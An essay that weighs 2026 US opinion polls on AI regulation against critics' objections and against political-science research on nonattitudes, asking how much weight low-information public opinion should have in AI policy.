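# Whether low-information public opinion should carry weight in AI policy

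## What the polls say, and what it means for opinion to carry weight

Researchers have polled the public for more than a decade on what they think of artificial intelligence (AI) and how they want governments to handle it. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys from around the world and finds that people in the United States and Britain are on the whole more concerned than optimistic, and that support for regulating AI consistently outweighs opposition. Most respondents know little about how AI systems work or what proposed laws would do.

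This has led to a dispute about how much the answers are worth. Some industry figures and officials call them uninformed, or the product of campaigning, and think they should not steer policy. AI safety advocates, who want stronger controls on the most capable systems, reply that the polls record people's values, which don't require technical training. The dispute rests on a much older question in democratic theory about how far a government should follow citizens who have not studied the issue.

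In September 2026, President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police their own safety, with voluntary measures such as outside assessments of their models in place of new federal rules. A day later, Quinnipiac University published a poll in which a vast majority wanted independent safety standards to be compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac had finished interviewing before the announcement, so its respondents were not judging the deal itself. But they did have a view on whether safety standards should be voluntary or compulsory, which raises the practical question of whether that view should have carried weight, and how much.

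### The polls

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on September 24–28, 2026. It drew them from a probability panel, whose members are recruited by random sampling rather than volunteering. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought development was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a reprint of the Associated Press story, adds that 27% thought the pace was about right. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting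 innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% from a February survey, close to AP-NORC's 64%. In the Pew survey, another 19% chose "about right", 2% chose "too slowly" and 16% were "not sure". AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for unsure respondents. Undecided people may choose "about right" or "too slow" when they have to pick an answer, in which case the "too fast" share doesn't depend on them. This is only a guess, because different pollsters ran the two surveys seven months apart.

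Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults on September 24–27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 73% are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very, 35% somewhat) and 25% are not. When asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% against.

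Both of those polls are snapshots. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania went back to the same people, which is more useful for judging whether the answers reflect settled views. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both waves. All came from a probability panel that answers mostly online, and the margin of error was about 3.5 points each time. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% and then 68%, a difference that sampling error could produce, and the share who thought it had done too much was 8% both times. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly over ten years was 42% and then 39%. Pessimism does not fully explain the support for regulation. In the first wave, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic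 about AI’s Impact* (2026), 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive still thought the government had done too little.

A total can stay steady even when many people change their answers, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. So Annenberg also calculated the correlation between people's spring and summer answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People answering at random would score near 0. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for frequency of AI use, which respondents know first-hand (though some people's use will really have changed in four months). The 0.64 apparently leaves out the roughly 12% who gave no definite answer in at least one wave, and Annenberg published no such figure for the regulation question, the most relevant one here.

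Opinion shifted more in another polling series. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) reported for the polling project Navigator Research that 49% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 41% unfavorably in December 2025. By September 2026, 42% viewed it favorably and 51% unfavorably.

### Concern without priority

Few American voters rank AI among their top issues, although the Quinnipiac numbers alone might suggest that it would dominate politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument of 3,008 registered voters nationwide, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who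 thought extinction was likely and named AI, so most of the 6% must have chosen AI for some other reason.

AI's salience, meaning how important people find it compared with other issues, has risen since. Boudreau reported that 16% of respondents named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September, up from 7% in December, against 60% for the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy and 38% for health care. The Argument asked a different question, so its 6% and Boudreau's 16% don't form a trend. Just before the November midterm elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, health care and the Iran war as voters' leading concerns.

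8 in 10 people call human control of AI extremely or very important, while 6% put AI in their top two issues. This is partly because the questions ask for different things. A respondent rating a list of issues can call every one very important, but a respondent ranking them has to choose among them. Someone who puts rent and medical bills first may still want action on AI.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. Helplessness may also keep people from voting on fears they sincerely hold. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its story on the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* and described driverless trucks taking over the highway he knows. He then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

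Voting on AI policy would be hard anyway. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a survey of registered voters, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but 16% had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, the most for any of seven issues. Labow reported that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job with AI. Elections usually turn opinion into pressure on officials, but they do this badly when an issue ranks low among voters' priorities and the parties have not clearly divided over it. Polls then become most of the evidence of what the public wants.

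In Annenberg's summer survey, 24% of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. This measures exposure, which is easier to gain than understanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes Americans' knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep", and the institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, has no motive to belittle the public.

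### What one answer can stand for

Suppose a pollster asks Ruth, a bakery owner, whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows them down. She has heard something on the radio about an AI breaking into a company's computers, but she could not name a law on the subject. She says yes, and the pollster records one more supporter.

Her yes is a *low-information opinion*: an answer to a policy question from someone who knows few of the relevant facts. The term describes how much she knows, but not why she said yes. She may be applying a long-held belief to a new product. Perhaps an inspector checks her ovens every year, and she has believed for two decades that people who sell risky things shouldn't inspect their own work.

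Or perhaps she had never thought about the matter, and said yes because the pollster was waiting and yes sounded friendlier than no. Her answer would then be a *nonattitude*, made up on the spot without any prior opinion, and next month she might as easily say no. The pollster would record the same answer in both cases. Re-interviewing people, as Annenberg did, is one way to tell the two apart, though political scientists disagree about what unstable answers prove.

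*Latent opinion* is the view Ruth would come to hold if AI became prominent and she felt its effects. Suppose a company builds a data center, a warehouse of computers that run AI systems, outside her town, and her electricity bill goes up. She will soon have an opinion, which may be stronger than the one she gave the pollster, or about something else. Something similar seems to have happened across much of the country in 2026. Opposition to a new data center in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two survey waves, and by about the same amount among people who answered both times. Rozansky (2026), in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, noted that views of AI in general barely moved over the same months. Jain compared this to abortion. Voters had consistently told pollsters that they opposed ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that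 protected abortion rights, but the polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned it.

*Considered opinion* is the view Ruth would hold after balanced information and discussion, such as a weekend with briefing papers that both sides accept, experts to question, and other citizens who disagree with her. She might then want standards for only the largest developers, or decide that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Latent opinion is also a view she does not hold today, but it is formed by events and campaigns, and she may hear only one side. The two can conflict. She might want a ban after an accident but a licensing scheme after the weekend of discussion. An official who promises to follow "what people would really think" has to specify which of the two that means.

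### Five kinds of weight

People who argue over whether public opinion should "count" often mean different things by that word. For example, Congress might have to respond to Quinnipiac's finding of 86% support for independent safety standards.

| Kind of weight | What it asks of Congress |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda | Take up the question and reach a decision, which may be no |
| One reason among others | Count the support in favor of the standards, alongside cost, feasibility and security, which may outweigh it |
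| Tie-breaker | Adopt the standards if the other reasons come out even; otherwise ignore the support |
| Veto | Pass nothing the public rejects, such as a law forbidding the standards; adopting them remains optional |
| Binding mandate | Adopt the standards, whatever the other reasons |

Let *r* be the balance of all the other reasons for a rule, positive if they favor it, and *p* the balance of public opinion. If opinion is one reason among others, Congress adopts the rule when *r* + *wp* is greater than zero, where *w* is how much opinion counts. If opinion is a tie-breaker, *p* matters only when *r* is zero. If it is a veto, a sufficiently negative *p* blocks the rule however large *r* is, but a positive *p* does not require Congress to adopt it. If it is a mandate, *p* alone decides. If opinion has only agenda weight, *p* affects whether anyone works out *r* but plays no part in the decision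 itself.

Each kind of weight requires different evidence. Agenda weight requires only that many people see a problem, even if they are wrong about it or have no idea what to do. The 2026 polls easily meet that requirement. Ruth's ignorance of AI law is no objection here, because she wants Congress to find out about the law. Low salience is a better objection, since legislative time is scarce and voters put other issues first. That is a reason to put AI behind the cost of living, but not to leave it off the agenda, since legislatures deal with plenty of issues that hardly any voter would list in their top two.

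To count as one reason among others, a preference should be reasonably steady and concern something the respondents can judge. Dreksler and colleagues support giving public opinion this kind of weight. They call public views inputs to policymaking and warn that governance that ignores them risks losing legitimacy and effectiveness. The 86% result meets the standard fairly well, because the question mentioned slower AI as a drawback and people accepted it, though it mentioned no other drawback. In the same poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and as Claims Journal pointed out, the results don't show how respondents rank that against safety. A legislator can fairly conclude that most Americans would accept slower AI, but not that they would accept falling behind China, since the pollsters didn't ask them about that.

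In Annenberg's spring wave, 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% were not sure. By contrast, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little. If lawyers and administrators found the case for each level of government equally good, the 52% to 15% split would be a decent reason to choose the federal government, but it would be a poor reason to override them if they favored the states.

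Vetoes suit questions where people can refuse a definite proposal without having to design an alternative. A nearby data center is such a proposal, and the 61% who oppose one in their area are talking about their own bills, water and surroundings. By August 2026 New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. Information still matters here, since *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that many people remained unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. A local veto would also apply only to the site. Opposing a nearby data center is not the same as opposing the AI systems that run inside it, which could run in another state instead.

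A binding mandate needs an instruction definite enough to carry out, and the polls come closest to one on the pace of development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together, 77% opposed carrying on at the present speed, but neither course had a majority. If those who want to stop also prefer slowing down to carrying on, then slowing down beats carrying on by a wide margin. It also beats stopping if everyone outside the 30% would rather slow down than stop. Under those assumptions, the poll does yield a majority instruction to slow down, but one too vague for Congress to enact. Congress would have to decide which companies to restrain, by what measure, for how long, and what to do if Chinese developers keep going, and the 77% expressed no view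 on any of those questions.

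## Arguments that the polls should be discounted

Critics of the AI polls argue that campaigners manufactured the public's fear, that the fear rests on false claims, that pollsters ask loaded questions, and that people who say they fear AI keep using it. They often make several of these arguments at once, but answering one does little to answer the others. For example, a poll with fair questions will still record beliefs that an advertising campaign created.

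### Manufactured fear

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of groups that a few billionaires fund to spread alarm about AI catastrophe. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good. By her count, those donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. As evidence that the money had changed minds, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of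 people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng objects more narrowly to organizations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction from AI, though he thinks they are wrong. He cites a large study in which a British group tested alarming messages. Messages about extinction largely failed, those about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage did better, and those about job loss and harm to children also moved people to act.

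Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, has changed his mind more than once about the people who warn about AI. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports that in January 2026 he said well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". According to PC Gamer, he questioned their intentions but granted that they say a lot of "very sensible things". Ma (2026) reported that in the spring he thought they were trying to be helpful and that their predictions would backfire. By September he told CBS that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what the reasons were. Hong (2026) points out in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Nvidia's market value has jumped with demand for AI.

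President Trump went furthest, posting on September 14, 2026, that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season, as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation that set off the latest alarm, that of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

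A belief isn't false because somebody paid to spread it. If a charity with one rich donor persuades Ruth, the bakery owner, to install a smoke alarm, the donor's wealth is no reason for her to take it down. She would have reason to doubt the charity's message if it would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, because the message would then give her no evidence about them. So the argument that a campaign manufactured the poll answers needs three premises: the campaign caused the answers, it would have caused them whether or not AI was dangerous, and the respondents have no other grounds for them.

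Sacks offers little support for the claim that the campaign caused the answers. China and the United States differ in economic growth, press freedom and much else that could affect how people see AI. He also described the campaign as global, so a gap between two countries is an odd way to detect it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that the Global North as a whole leans pessimistic and the Global South more optimistic, so an explanation of the American figure probably has to account for the others too. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders, pays for technical safety research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the $1 billion is not an advertising budget.

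The fears people report also don't match the ones donors are said to have paid to spread. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists fears about jobs, electricity rates, the wealthy getting richer and environmental harm. In Roytburg's article, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Sacks that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss. Ng's evidence supports Adelstein, because if extinction messages largely failed, they can't have produced most of the backlash.

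This reply has a limit, since most of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, and campaigners may well have helped to spread that idea. But AI companies spread it too. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes Sacks himself saying of their chief executives that "they're scaring the bejeezus out of the public". The executives may be exaggerating to impress investors, or they may mean what they say. Someone who is frightened because a product's makers call it dangerous is at least responding to people who know the product. Trump, mocking the executives' business sense, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His question is also a problem for the view that the warnings are self-serving. Ng's answer is that big companies talk up the danger to block free open-source competitors. That motive explains support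 for rules on rivals better than it explains the laboratory heads' call to slow their own work.

On September 19 Trump blamed Democrats for what he called a hoax and said it had begun with an attack on data centers. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, checked this claim against a New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters, in which 61% opposed building data centers for AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Given this gap, Democratic politicians may well have amplified the opposition, but they can hardly have created it among nearly half of Republicans.

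If paid persuasion discredits opinions, it must also discredit those favorable to the industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced shared tracking links in November 2026 and concluded that a marketing firm had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most posts showed no sign of sponsorship. One of the exceptions named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns were connected to a group linked to Sacks. The outlet belongs to a critic of the industry, and it inferred the payments from the links. Still, a legislator who discounted all opinion that paid persuasion might have influenced would know less about the public, and would not thereby have a reason to favor lighter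 rules.

Spending doesn't reliably shape public opinion. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI billionaires spent heavily on the 2026 elections without gaining the political support they had hoped for. Messages probably work best when they fit something people already suspect, and message-testers look for messages that do. Ng's criticism of them is fair, because an organization that moves from extinction to warfare to children according to what tests well is not trying to inform anyone. But the criticism applies to the organization, and a father who hears its message about children may have good reasons of his own to agree.

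Sacks and Huang sometimes argue instead that fear is harmful. In January, Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026). If he is right, the government has a reason to argue with the public or even overrule it, but no reason to doubt that the polls measure what the public thinks.

### False beliefs

Ng also argues that much of the fear is mistaken. He thinks that people greatly overestimate the environmental harm from data centers, and that companies that hired too many workers during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. He argues that such errors lead to bad regulation, and compares AI to nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear energy, the fear stifled construction, and the fuels burned instead caused millions of premature deaths from air pollution and a massive increase in carbon emissions.

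A false belief is grounds for discounting a poll answer only if the answer depends on it. Suppose Ruth believes that a data center would drain her town's water supply, and an engineer shows her that it wouldn't. She might well drop her opposition to the building, but she would have no reason to drop her view that AI companies should meet independent safety standards, because she never based that view on water. Ng's two examples therefore apply much more to polls about data centers and jobs than to polls about safety testing.

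The nuclear comparison shows that excessive caution can kill people, and that these victims are easy to overlook, since pollsters can't interview a patient who died because a medicine was delayed. But applying the comparison to AI requires assuming that fears of AI are overblown, which is what the two sides dispute. People can now call fears of nuclear power overblown because reactors have run for decades and researchers have counted the deaths. The most capable AI models have no comparable record, and in other cases, such as asbestos and leaded gasoline, the reassurances turned out to be wrong. The history of nuclear power also mostly shows the harm of not building reactors, and doesn't suggest that they should have gone uninspected. American voters prefer safety standards for AI to a ban by a wide margin.

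Misinformation can also make people less worried about AI. Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, which is more certainty than anyone can have about the effects of a new technology. A respondent reassured by that claim would hold a poorly grounded opinion, yet nobody proposes excluding unworried people from the polls. Correcting everyone's errors might not make the public any less worried.

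### The wording of the questions

The most detailed attack on a single AI poll is *Polling as Propaganda*, published in March 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF accuses the polling firm Blue Rose Research of offering false choices, priming respondents with loaded language and headlining the alarming results. It calls the firm's report a Democratic Party messaging document.

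Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* supports much of this argument. Its last slide of results covers more than a thousand videos and charts, by topic, how much they raised support for Democrats. A sample script beside the chart says AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but ITIF finds no credible basis for that figure. Measuring how well such a script wins votes is campaign work, even if the firm does other work too.

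The complaint about false choices is about half right. Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or giving companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Helping workers won by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. Anyone who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys had no suitable answer, and choosing between lower profits and lost jobs is not hard for most people. But when ITIF quotes the question, it leaves out the words "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world", which were the strongest argument for the pro-company option.

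ITIF's other charges are weaker. The phrase about using technology to "stack the deck" against Americans comes from Blue Rose's summary for readers, not from a survey question. Blue Rose asked respondents whether America is rigged for the elite or mostly fair for everyone, and 64% chose rigged, but that survey was in December 2025, three months before its main AI questions. Blue Rose has not disclosed the order of the March questions, so some priming is still possible.

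ITIF also says that Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, an even split of 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic about AI's future development, while leading with the 69% who think an AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Both numbers are on the same slide, and its heading begins with the point that Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". ITIF treats the even split as the public's actual sentiment, but doesn't mention that when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

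In 2025 the pollster Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* gives a plausible explanation for the difference. Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 adults and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Among those who had considered only their own lives, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed. A question about whether AI is good or bad therefore combines a question about people's own lives with one about society, and a slight change of wording can alter how much each affects the answers. This is a strong reason to give such questions little weight in policy.

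Poll questions about particular rules are harder to discount. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. Most of its questions were *forced choice*, meaning that respondents had to pick between two policies rather than approve or reject one. This guards against the habit of agreeing with whatever is proposed. The institute says it set each option against its strongest objection. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

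The "no regulation" option was a weak alternative, however, because it placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, whereas Huang says that existing law should hold the companies accountable. The majority was smaller against more realistic alternatives. Required government review beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Across eight questions on federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute presents these as eight framings of one issue, but they also describe different policies, so the 19-point range is not purely an effect of wording. The institute concedes in its web summary that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

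The institute asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 86% agreed. This is its most quotable result but also its least informative, because the question specified no mechanism or cost, and it is hard to think why anyone would disagree.

Its questions on data centers are more revealing. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose a ban. When the alternative was one with guardrails, support for the same ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated center. Respondents may not have been confused, since someone who prefers a regulated center to a ban, and a ban to an unregulated center, would answer the two questions differently without changing her mind. But a headline that 57% want a ban would badly mislead a town council that could set conditions.

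Critics are right to be wary of how sponsors describe results like these. The institute reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data center with guardrails, but the only other choice in that question was evidently a center without rules. When a ban was also an option, less than half chose the regulated center. The institute also wrote its own questions and reviewed them internally. Its respondents had volunteered for online panels, and the stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for how volunteers may differ from other voters. However, the institute publishes its full wording and results, so readers can check for such problems, and Annenberg and AP-NORC got broadly similar answers from randomly recruited panels.

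Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. When forced to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. The firm had found similar results a year earlier, and had also found that most voters wanted to keep the lead.

Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports a closer result from 1,000 registered voters in March. Asked which was the bigger risk, 43% said letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead, and 23% were not sure. Part of the difference may come from offering a "not sure" option. Among those who did choose, 57% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, again a majority. For the order to reverse, more than 70% of the unsure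 would have to call strict regulation the bigger risk. Comparing two risks also takes more knowledge than stating a policy preference, so it makes sense that more people were unsure.

| Choice offered | Stricter option | Looser option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required or voluntary review (AI Policy Institute) | 65% | 22% | 13% |
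| Government-led or company-led standards (AI Policy Institute) | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might help China (Napolitan News Service) | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% | 13% |

In every version of the question, including those that mention China, more people choose binding rules than choose voluntary rules or none. That preference deserves some weight in Congress. But the size of the majority changes between versions, and the apparent demand for bans depends on what other options are offered. The figures of 78% and 86% support for AI regulation therefore reflect the question as much as public opinion.

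Near the end of its critique, ITIF denies that "the underlying public anxieties about AI are manufactured" and says that concerns about technological displacement deserve serious policy attention. It objects to what Blue Rose built on those anxieties, and its critique does not support Sacks's argument.

### Using AI while fearing it

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, has suggested that people's behavior contradicts what they tell pollsters. According to longportapp.cn's summary of *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook*, an episode of the firm's podcast, he said that polls show panic about AI replacing people, yet people are wildly adopting it. Economists have long preferred to judge what people want by what they do, because people can say they want something without having to act on it.

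Pew found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, while 16% expect AI to benefit society (TechSpot, 2026, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*). Not all AI use is voluntary. Pew also found that 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results, whether or not the reader asked for them (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*). Much voluntary use is also light. Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, cites Gallup surveys of Generation Z in which 31% used AI only monthly or every few months and 19% never did. Over the year, the share using it at all rose from 79% to 81%, while the share who felt angry about it rose from 22% to 31%.

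But even enthusiastic use wouldn't contradict support for regulation. Ruth uses her ovens every day and wants an inspector to check them. Her use shows that she thinks an oven is worth having, and her support for inspections shows that she thinks ovens can burn down a bakery. In the same way, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes Americans who regularly ask AI about their health and their budgets and who also want lawmakers to rein it in. (Navigator publishes message guidance too, so ITIF's warning about polls with a political purpose applies to it.)

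The argument from use also assumes that if something is worth doing for one person, it is worth having everyone do it. Let *b* be the benefit one user gets from AI, and let *c* be the total harm her use does, spread evenly over *n* people. She gains by using AI whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*. If all *n* people do the same, each gains *b* and suffers *c*, so whenever *c* is greater than *b*, they would all be better off under a rule that stopped them. Suppose her use is worth $10 to her and does $100 of harm, spread over a million people. Her share of that harm is a hundredth of a cent, so it makes sense for her both to use AI and to vote for the rule. Drivers who want limits on exhaust fumes are in the same position, and people don't usually call them hypocrites for driving.

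Those numbers are invented, and chatbots may do far less harm than good, but that is a claim about *b* and *c*, which the number of users can't settle. People use the chatbots that exist now, while much of what they tell pollsters is about systems that companies have yet to build. Second Raven's interviews suggest that people easily hold both attitudes, because they judge AI by its usefulness when they think of themselves and by its wider effects when they think of society.

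How many people use AI is good evidence on narrower questions. If a legislator proposed banning chatbots outright, the fact that half the country uses them would predict the reaction better than a poll in which people said they were worried. Widespread use may also show that many fears are less intense than the poll percentages suggest, since few people who believed disaster was close would carry on quite as before. But a frightened person might also keep using a chatbot, knowing that giving it up would do nothing to slow the companies.

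## Whether people who have not thought about AI hold opinions about it

People can answer even a fairly worded question without holding an opinion on it. If a respondent says yes to independent safety standards only because the pollster is waiting, her answer is a nonattitude. The argument for ignoring nonattitudes is that public opinion gives a government a reason to act because it expresses what citizens want, and an answer made up on the spot doesn't, since the respondent might as easily have given the opposite one. The argument also holds that most answers to questions about AI policy are nonattitudes, so most of them give a government no reason to act.

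A legislator who discards these answers gains no reason to favor lighter rules, just as she gains none by discarding answers that paid persuasion may have shaped. She still has to consider Ruth's interests. People have an interest in bridges that stay up, whether or not they have an opinion on bridge standards. In the notation used earlier, discarding the answers sets *p*, the balance of public opinion, to zero and leaves *r*, the balance of all other reasons, unchanged.

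How many answers really are nonattitudes is an empirical question, which political scientists have been arguing about since the 1960s.

### Asking the same people again

In his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse used a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported that on a typical policy question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice in a row, when ten would have done so by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, puts the correlations between answers two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5. The national totals hardly moved, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. Gradual changes of mind would not easily explain this, because steady drift should reduce a correlation of 0.4 over two years to about 0.16 (0.4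 × 0.4) over four.

Converse proposed that the public consisted of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random. Suppose 20 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 80 flip a coin at each interview. At the second interview, 40 of the coin-flippers switch sides and 40 give the same answer again, so 60 people look consistent, though only 20 of them have an opinion. After a third interview, 40 people still look consistent, 20 of them by chance.

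He tested this model on whether the government should leave things like electrical power and housing to private business. According to Kuklinski and Peyton (2007), in *Belief Systems and Political Decision Making*, he chose the question because hardly anyone discussed it then, so people with real opinions had little cause to change them. In a 1970 paper on nonattitudes, he reported that many respondents said they had no opinion, that most of those who did answer seemed to do so at random, and that only about 20% held stable views across all three interviews. The model fitted this question almost perfectly. It fitted the others less well, apparently because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

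This result should worry anyone who relies on AI polls, because most questions about AI regulation also ask what the government should control and what it should leave to business. But AI is constantly in the news, unlike power and housing at the time. When Converse and his colleague Markus repeated the exercise with interviews from the 1970s, most policy answers were again unstable, but those on abortion, busing and the legalization of marijuana were highly stable. The 0.64 that Annenberg found for AI's expected impact on the country is above Converse's usual range. The comparison is loose, since Annenberg waited about four months rather than two years and asked for an expectation rather than a policy preference. The figure is some evidence that Americans' general view of AI isn't random, but little evidence about their views on any particular law.

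Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed Converse's interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing almost all the inconsistency in answers to vague questions. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, compares this kind of error to a bathroom scale that reads 20 or 30 pounds too high or too low at random. A person's answers could likewise change between interviews while their opinion stayed the same. Achen noted that Converse had revised the questions before putting them to members of Congress, because the simplistic wording made them hard to answer. Converse replied that the same team had written questions on other subjects that got steady answers, and was unlikely to have been incompetent only on public policy.

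Asking people the same yes-or-no question three times can't show whether most of them have no opinion or everyone has a weak one. In Converse's model, 80 people in 100 have no opinion and answer as if flipping a coin. Suppose instead that everyone has a weak opinion, so that half the public says yes to a policy 72% of the time and the other half says yes 28% of the time. In both cases, about 60 people in 100 will give the same answer the first two times, and about 40 will give it all three times.

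Achen therefore tested whether poorly informed respondents changed their answers more than well-informed ones, as they should if the cause was a lack of opinions. He found almost no difference, which is what we would expect if the questions were the cause. Zaller says later researchers with richer data have usually found that knowledge explains some of the randomness but not all of it. For example, interviewers asked the same people a question about government services in 1990 and 1992. About 54% gave the same or a similar answer both times, 17% moved a long way along the scale, 21% had an opinion only once, and 7% never had one. The best-informed people's answers were much more stable than those of the least informed. So Converse was right that some people answer without having an opinion, but people whose answers change may still have one.

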